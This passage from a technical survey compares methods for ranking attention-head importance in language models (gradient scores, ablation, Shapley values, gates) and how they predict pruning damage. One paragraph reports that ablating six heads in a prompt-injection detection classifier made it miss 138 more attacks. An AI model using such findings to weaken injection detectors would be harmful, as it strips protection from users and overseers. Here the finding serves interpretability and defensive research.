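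A head's score was its attention from the question to the hidden number, minus the same attention when the question was replaced with an uninformative one. The subtraction removes any tendency to attend to that part of the video regardless of the question. Across all eight models, the scores for spoken and displayed numbers had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.92. The top 5% of heads for spoken numbers shared 69% to 83% of their members with the top 5% for displayed numbers, whereas two random sets of the same size would have shared fewer than three heads.

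A banner of digits is still writing, so this test does not compare text with ordinary pictures. When Wang, Li and colleagues compared spoken digits with evidence in natural images, the correlations were lower. They conclude that what the model has to find matters more than whether the input is audio or visual. The matched videos give good support for the claim that form matters little when the content stays the same. The evidence that content matters is weaker, because the natural images came from a different benchmark and so differed in other ways too. The video scores also rest on only three combinations of video and number, though leaving any one out changed the correlations little.

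These scores measure attention, so by themselves they don't show that the models depend on the heads. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, zeroing the 5% of heads that scored highest for spoken numbers cut accuracy from 98.3% to 0%, while zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers left it at 96.9%.

They then zeroed only the heads that ranked in the top 20 for both speech and banners, 14 in this model and 10 in a second one, SALMONN Pro 4B. Although a very narrow task had picked out these heads, zeroing them lowered performance on all eight broader tests by more than zeroing random heads did. The extra drop was statistically significant on only four tests per model. On MathVista, which poses mathematics problems with pictures, the extra drop in the Qwen model was 22.3 points, compared with only 2.5 for an equal number of heads chosen with natural images.

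### A shared core or separate sets

These results may mean that a model has a core of heads that nearly every task needs. The universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama support this, as do the retrieval heads with broad uses and the finding that removing one task's heads from BERT damaged other tasks. Alternatively, each task may have its own set of heads. The evidence for this is the extra damage from removing a task's own heads, the image model's separate rankings, and the head in XLM-R that helped in Swahili but hurt in 14 other languages.

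Some heads probably matter across tasks and others only for particular tasks, in proportions that depend on the tasks. BERT relied largely on the same heads for the three sentence-pair tasks, but not for AG News. Causal Head Gating found many more heads that helped consistently across repeated fits on mathematics than on syntax, so the size of this consistent core also varies with the task.

A correlation between two tasks' scores over all heads cannot show whether the tasks share only a core of important heads or share all of them but have noisy scores, because it will be moderate in both cases. A better test would remove the heads that rank high on only one task and measure performance on both tasks with fresh examples. If those heads are specialised, removing them should hurt performance on that task but not on the other.

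### What averaging does to a rarely needed head

Researchers who want one score for general use often average over mixed data. If removing a head raises the loss by δ on a fraction f of inputs and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is fδ. For example, a head whose removal raises the loss by 2, but only on the 1% of texts that contain computer code, has an average effect of 0.02. It ranks below a head whose removal raises the loss by 0.05 on every text, even though users would notice only the loss of the first head, when working with code.

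The absolute values in the Taylor score do not prevent this dilution. A small sample can also contain no code at all, in which case the head scores exactly zero. The chance of this is 37% with 100 random texts, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one text with code.

Averaging over tasks instead of texts helps by giving rare tasks the same weight as common ones. Bansal and colleagues computed their overall ranking this way, from the mean of each head's scores on 14 tasks. But Taylor scores are in units of loss, and some tasks produce larger scores than others. Suppose two heads score 10 and 8 on one task and 0.1 and 0.9 on another. Their averages are 5.05 and 4.45, so the first task decides the order, even though the second task's scores differ by a factor of nine. Converting the scores to ranks within each task before averaging avoids this.

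Another option is to give higher scores to heads whose importance varies between inputs. Ancona and colleagues' pruning rule, the mean plus twice the standard deviation, gives the code head 0.42 and leaves the steady head at 0.05, which reverses their order. Taking each head's highest score on any task has a similar effect, but it also favors heads that score high by chance. If a useless head has a 1% chance of looking important on each of 14 independent tasks, it has a 13% chance of doing so on at least one. If every head in a model the size of OPT-66B were useless, around 600 could still look important on at least one task. Heads chosen by their best task therefore need a second measurement on new examples of that task.

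## How far the rankings agree with one another and with removal

Scores for the same heads can disagree even without measurement error. The table shows each method's scores for the five heads of the toy model. The last column shows how often repeated fits of learned gates keep a head when the penalty per head is below 1.

| Head | Taylor score | Removed alone | Random groups, 2% removed | Shapley value | Gate fits that keep it |
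|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 2 | About half |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 2 | About half |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | All |
| E | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | None |

Integrating the gradient with all gates moving together gives the same numbers as the Shapley value. Attention entropy, confidence and output size have no column because the toy heads have no attention patterns or output vectors.

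The scores disagree on A and B because of backup, and on D because of curvature. E's Taylor score is positive only because the method drops the sign. The last column shows "about half" for A and B because each fit keeps only one of them, and which one it keeps is arbitrary.

The rank correlations vary widely. Single removal has ρ = 0.46 with the Shapley value and −0.11 with the Taylor score, while the Taylor score and the Shapley value rank the heads in nearly opposite orders (ρ = −0.88). The example exaggerates these problems because its five heads were built to expose them, but it also shows that no ranking has to be best at every level of pruning. The next table gives the loss after removing the lowest-scoring heads first, with a range where ties allow more than one choice of heads.

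| Pruning order | Loss, two heads removed | Loss, three heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor score | 3 to 5 | 7 |
| Single removal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Learned gates, price raised as needed | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Best possible | 0.5 | 1.5 |

### What counts as agreement

If two random selections each take a share p of the heads, their expected overlap is about p/(2 − p). When each takes 10% of a model's 1,024 heads, this is 0.05, or about 10 shared heads among the 194 distinct heads selected. The overlap of 0.58 between two output-norm scores in Llama 3.1 8B was eleven times the chance level.

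Chance overlap is higher when both scores favour the same layers. Suppose two scores each pick 102 heads at random from the same 8 of the model's 32 layers. Those layers contain only 256 heads, so the expected overlap rises to 0.25. Two scores that only favour the same layers can therefore seem to agree about individual heads. For this reason, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* compares its top heads with random heads from the same layers.

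Noise lowers the observed correlation between two scores, just as it does between tasks. If one score has a reliability of 0.6 (its correlation with a repeat of itself on fresh examples) and the other 0.7, a true correlation of 0.9 would be observed as about 0.58, and a perfect one as only 0.65. This calculation assumes that the scores' errors are independent. Scores computed on the same examples share some noise, which can raise the observed correlation instead.

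Few papers on head scores report the scores' reliability, so readers usually can't make this correction. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) found that its gradient scores for the heads of BART-large, a model that reads one text and writes another, changed with the random seed and the learning rate. The paper averages the scores over training runs and sets aside the heads whose scores vary most. Each run produces a slightly different model, though, so some of this variation may be a real change in what the heads do.

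A correlation over all heads is also a poor measure of agreement about the top heads. Suppose two scores rank the same fraction f of heads first, in the same order, and rank the rest independently. In a large model, ρ is then about 3f(1 − f). If f is 0.03, ρ is about 0.09, which most readers would take to mean almost no agreement.

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of each of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3.1 70B by attribution patching, and also measures it exactly by replacing one head's output at a time with its average. Spearman's ρ between the two sets of scores was only 0.60, but the heads ranked highest were mostly the same. The two top-20 lists shared 95% of their heads, the top-50 lists 90% and the top-150 lists 91%. The overlap expected by chance is 0.4%, 1% and 3%.

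The ordinary correlation of the effect sizes was 0.983, because a few heads with large effects dominate it. The approximation can be used here to find the top heads, but not to rank all of them. Pinier and colleagues draw the same distinction, and add that results from one model don't establish the method's accuracy in the others.

### Pruning curves

Agreement between rankings and equal performance after pruning are different tests. In the toy model, the sets {A, C, D} and {B, C, D} have an overlap of only 0.5 but the same loss. Conversely, the removal orders E, A, B, C, D and E, A, C, B, D differ by one swap (ρ = 0.9), but after three removals their losses are 4.5 and 1.5.

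The best-known pruning curves come from Michel and colleagues (2019), who removed heads in order of their Taylor score, without retraining. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads, and BERT 40%, before performance fell sharply. Removing heads in order of the change in BLEU or accuracy when each was removed alone gave worse curves in both models.

This seems odd, because the Taylor score approximates the effect of removal, and the removal order even had an advantage. For translation, Michel and colleagues measured the single removals on the same test set they used for the pruning curve, but computed the gradients on older test sets.

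Even an exact measurement of the effect of removing one head only estimates the effect of removing fifty, and accuracy is a coarse measure to base that estimate on. Suppose a model answers every two-choice question correctly, with a logit difference of 1, and each of 25 heads shifts that difference by 0.3, up on a random half of the questions and down on the rest.

Removing any one of these heads doesn't change any answers, so each has an accuracy score of 0, the same as an idle head. Removing all twenty-five typically shifts the difference by 0.3 × √25 = 1.5 and makes about a fifth of the answers wrong. The Taylor score is about 0.08 for each of the twenty-five heads and 0 for an idle head, so pruning by Taylor score would remove the idle heads first. The Taylor score separates them because it uses the loss and takes the absolute value on each example. A removal score that did both would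 also separate them.

Signs may also matter, because an order based on signed differences starts with the heads whose removal improved the score, and the gains from removing several of them may not add up. Few of the translation model's single removals had a significant effect, so much of that order was probably noise as well. Michel and colleagues didn't test which of these explanations is right. Their result is good evidence that ranking heads by the change in BLEU or accuracy after single removals gives a poor pruning order. It is weak evidence that gradients are better than removal in general, because the two orders also differ in metric, data, sign and normalisation.

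Normalising the scores by layer may have made the Taylor ranking less accurate. When each kind of attention was pruned separately, the translation model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of its encoder or decoder self-attention heads, but removing more than 60% of the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder ruined its performance. Dividing by the size of a layer's scores hides such differences between layers.

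The value of any ranking also depends on how long the model has been trained. After the first two passes through the training data, removing heads from a smaller German–English model lowered performance in proportion to the share removed, so most heads seemed to matter about equally. From the tenth pass on, Michel and colleagues could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the BLEU score.

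McCarley, Chakravarti and Sil (2019), in *Structured Pruning of BERT-based Question Answering Models*, made a cleaner comparison of three ways to choose which heads to remove: at random, by the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, and with hard-concrete gates. Their BERT model finds the answer to a question in a passage, or reports that the passage has none. They trained only the gates and kept the model's own weights fixed, so the remaining heads couldn't learn to compensate for the removed ones.

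Removing heads at random made performance collapse quickly. Removing them by gradient score preserved more performance, and using gates preserved the most. The gates closed 48% of the heads and lowered F1 by less than 5 points from 75. In the larger BERT model, gates removed 44.3% of the heads and lowered F1 only from 84.6 to 84.2.

The gradient score also did worse than other methods in further comparisons. Gates beat it by a wide margin when Li and colleagues kept only 24 of BERT's heads. Truncated Shapley values beat it by 0.6 points on average in XLM-R, and the attribution score of Hao and colleagues beat it at 10% of heads on MNLI. Each of these methods evaluates a head while other heads are missing or turned down, as in a pruned model. The gradient score is computed with every head in place, and Guo and Sheridan warn that such scores become outdated after the first removal.

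### What retraining hides

In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) pruned heads at random from a 144-head translation model, then trained it for 30 more passes through the data. With 60% of its heads gone, the model lost at most 0.15 BLEU on either of two language pairs. With half of its heads gone and 10 more passes of training, BERT lost under 1% accuracy on average.

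They then tested whether it helps to spare the important heads. Following Voita and colleagues, they treated the lower layers of self-attention and the higher layers of encoder-decoder attention as important. One set of models kept more heads in those layers and the other kept fewer. The table gives BLEU scores for English–Russian, where the unpruned model scored 29.09.

| Heads pruned | Important layers spared | Important layers pruned most |
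|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Sparing the important layers gave a higher BLEU score in three comparisons and a lower one in two. The differences were between 0.13 and 0.40 BLEU, and the standard deviation across random choices of heads was about 0.2, so there is no sign of a benefit.

This result doesn't show that importance scores fail to predict the effect of removal. Budhraja and colleagues chose heads by layer and at random within each layer, so they didn't test a score for individual heads. Long retraining can also make up for a bad choice of heads. McCarley and colleagues cut 60.1% of the heads and 78.4% of the feed-forward units from the larger BERT model, which lowered F1 from 84.6 to 67.8. One more pass of training raised it to 81.5. A recovery of that size could easily hide a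 difference between two rankings.

In BERT, removing all the heads in a block of middle layers did more harm than removing those in the same number of layers from the top and bottom in 14 of 16 comparisons, even after retraining. McCarley and colleagues' gates also kept more heads in the middle layers than near either end. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement is decent evidence that BERT's middle layers matter more, at least on tasks like these.

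*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) uses the same distinction to explain a dispute over whether heads with readable attention patterns are the important ones. Studies that hold the other heads fixed mostly found no strong connection. Studies that let the other heads adapt through training found that the surviving heads tend to have recognisable roles. The paper cautions that if the heads change a lot during that training, a surviving head may no longer correspond to any one head of the original model. The two kinds of study would then be ranking different objects.

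### Five rankings of the same heads

Pinier and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison in September 2026, on 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete an abstract pattern after three solved examples. They saw a sequence of words of the form AAABAAA and had to supply B. The researchers gave each head five scores.

- The patching score estimates how much restoring the head's average output in a scrambled prompt raises the probability of the right answer.
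- The concept score measures how far the head's outputs group together items with the same pattern, whatever words, symbols or answer format they use.
- The brain score compares the similarities between the head's outputs for eight patterns with those in the EEG recordings of people solving the same patterns.
- The repetition and novelty scores measure how closely the head's attention resembles a template that favours repeated symbols or the odd one out.

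They then zeroed heads cumulatively, starting with the highest score, and compared the accuracy with that from removing the same number of random heads. Each figure is the peak of the curve averaged over all 17 models.

| Ranking | Largest accuracy loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
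| Brain | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty | At most 0.3 points | – |

In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the top 125 heads by patching score (2.4% of the total) cut accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This ranking unsurprisingly did best, since the patching score measures the probability of the right answer on the same kind of problem, though it was computed by restoring outputs on open-ended questions and tested by deleting them on multiple-choice ones.

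The brain score's rank correlation with the patching score averaged 0.017 across the models, which is close to zero. Removing heads in order of brain score still did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. The two findings are compatible because a correlation over thousands of heads mostly reflects heads that hardly matter. Part of the extra damage could also come from depth, since the random heads were matched in number but not in layer.

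Removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy was still 63.5% after the 800 most novelty-like heads were removed, while the median after removing 800 random heads was below 50%. The score therefore helps predict the effect of removal, and someone could use it to prune heads for this task. But when a few heads are vital, a score can beat random removal just by avoiding them. A random 800 of the 5,120 heads includes about three of the top 20, so any selection that misses those 20 will look good.

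### Lists that barely overlap

Two related scores can rank almost entirely different heads at the top. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To compute one of them, the induction score, they show the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice in a row and measure how much attention the head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time.

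The function-vector score is a patching measure. Researchers take a prompt with ten worked examples of a task, such as matching words to their opposites, and shuffle the answers. They then replace a head's output with its average over prompts whose examples have the correct answers, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.

In seven of the 12 models, the two scores' top 2% of heads had no heads in common, and in the other five they shared 5% to 15%. These figures are less informative than they look because the lists are short. The top 2% of GPT-2 small is about three heads, and two unrelated scores would almost always have none of these in common. In a model with 1,024 heads, an overlap of 5% to 15% is one to three heads, compared with 0.4 expected by chance.

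Yin and Steinhardt's second, better measure is where the top heads by one score rank on the other. In most models they were at around the 90th to 95th percentile, whereas they would be near the 50th if the scores were unrelated. Yin and Steinhardt don't use a correlation over all heads because a long tail of heads scores low on both.

Because of this relation, removing heads by one score alone can make the behavior it measures seem more important than it is. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the top induction heads hurt the models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. When they spared heads in the top 2% by function-vector score, the damage in models above a billion parameters was about the same as from removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage when they spared the top induction heads.

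The order reverses when the metric changes. Olsson and colleagues had measured learning from context by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads harmed this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Each ranking therefore matched the effect of removal on its own outcome.

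*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* compares two rankings of attention heads in language models trained to report one of their own internal values, such as the activation of a single neuron. Both rankings come from mean-ablating each head. One ranks heads by the damage to reports of naturally occurring values, and the other by the damage to reports of values that the researchers had inserted. The rankings partly agreed, as their top heads overlapped clearly more than random heads from the same layers.

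To test whether one ranking can replace the other, the paper removes up to thirty heads in each ranking's order and measures the area under the damage curve for the same outcome. The transfer ratio is the area from the other outcome's ranking divided by the area from the outcome's own ranking, with a maximum of 1. Heads ranked on natural values transferred better to inserted values than the other way round. Correlation and overlap cannot show this asymmetry. The ratio can be high even for two lists with no heads in common, if the heads in both matter for the outcome.

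Even the number of important heads depends on the score. The same paper estimates it from the scores s as

effective heads = (Σs)² / Σs²

which equals k when k heads score the same and all others score 0. For the positive scores in the toy model, single removal gives 3²/5 = 1.8 effective heads, and the Shapley value gives 7²/13 = 3.8.

Sometimes removing the top-ranked heads has too little effect to show which ranking is better. Bouger and colleagues found that removing the six heads ranked highest by a score combining size and direction did the most damage to the detection of prompt injection attacks. For the heads behind correct "benign" verdicts, ranking by direction alone did the most damage, lowering F1 by 0.015 compared with 0.009 for the combined score. Removing the combined score's six "benign" heads also made the classifier miss 138 more attacks but misjudge only 9 more benign prompts,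 so those heads weren't specific to benign verdicts. The experiment doesn't favour any of the criteria, because the differences are small and a different score did best for each group.

### Which comparisons are missing

The table lists the most direct evidence for each pair of methods. A pruning comparison shows which ranking works better for removing many heads, but not how similar the two rankings are.

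| Pair of methods | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching and exact patching | Llama 3.1 70B (Pinier and colleagues) | ρ = 0.60, 95% of top 20 shared |
| Attribution patching and exact patching | Four smaller models (Zhang and Wang) | Kendall's τ as low as 0.35 and as high as 0.72 |
| Zero and counterfactual ablation | GPT-2 small (Li and Janson) | ρ = 0.59 |
| Regression on random groups and single removal | Llama 3.1 8B (Bair and colleagues) | A third to just over half of top five shared |
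| Direct contribution and activation patching | Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B (Gema and colleagues) | Two and three of top ten shared |
| Taylor score and single removal | BERT and a translation model (Michel and colleagues) | Pruning curves only |
| Taylor score and learned gates | BERT (McCarley and colleagues) | Pruning curves only |
| Taylor score and Shapley value | XLM-R (Held and Yang) | Pruning curves only |
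| Single removal and Shapley value | – | No direct comparison known |
| Learned gates and Shapley value | – | No direct comparison known |

Causal Head Gating comes closest to comparing gate scores with another ranking. Nam and colleagues check the gates against earlier patching studies, but they do not report a correlation over all heads.

The missing comparisons are feasible in a model as small as GPT-2 small, where even a decent estimate of the Shapley values takes only some tens of thousands of runs. Computing every score on two separate halves of the data would also give each score's reliability, and so the highest correlation two scores could reach if noise were the only reason they disagreed.

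The survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports rank correlations with ablation across BERT's heads of only 0.28 for gradient scores, 0.35 for attention rollout and 0.41 for integrated gradients, with three or four heads shared between top-ten lists. Unless another source for these figures turns up, they are not evidence about rankings of heads. The survey credits the 0.28 to a 2019 paper by Serrano and Smith, but earlier describes that paper as comparing the attention that *tokens* receive with gradient measures of how much those tokens matter. Attention rollout also traces information between tokens, by multiplying attention matrices, and doesn't give each head a score.

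Several of the survey's other claims don't match the papers it cites. It credits Michel and colleagues with showing that accuracy, perplexity and loss give contradictory rankings of the same heads. But they used BLEU for one model and accuracy for the other, and they compared two pruning orders, not several metrics. The survey also claims that 70% to 90% of BERT's heads can be removed with minimal loss, far more than the 40% Michel and colleagues reported.

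Voita and colleagues found that heads attending to neighbouring words scored high on relevance and confidence, and that their gates were among the last to close. The survey wrongly reports that these heads were among the least important by ablation. Voita and colleagues also trained gates on all the heads together, but the survey says they removed each of the 48 encoder heads in turn and sorted the heads by the loss in BLEU.
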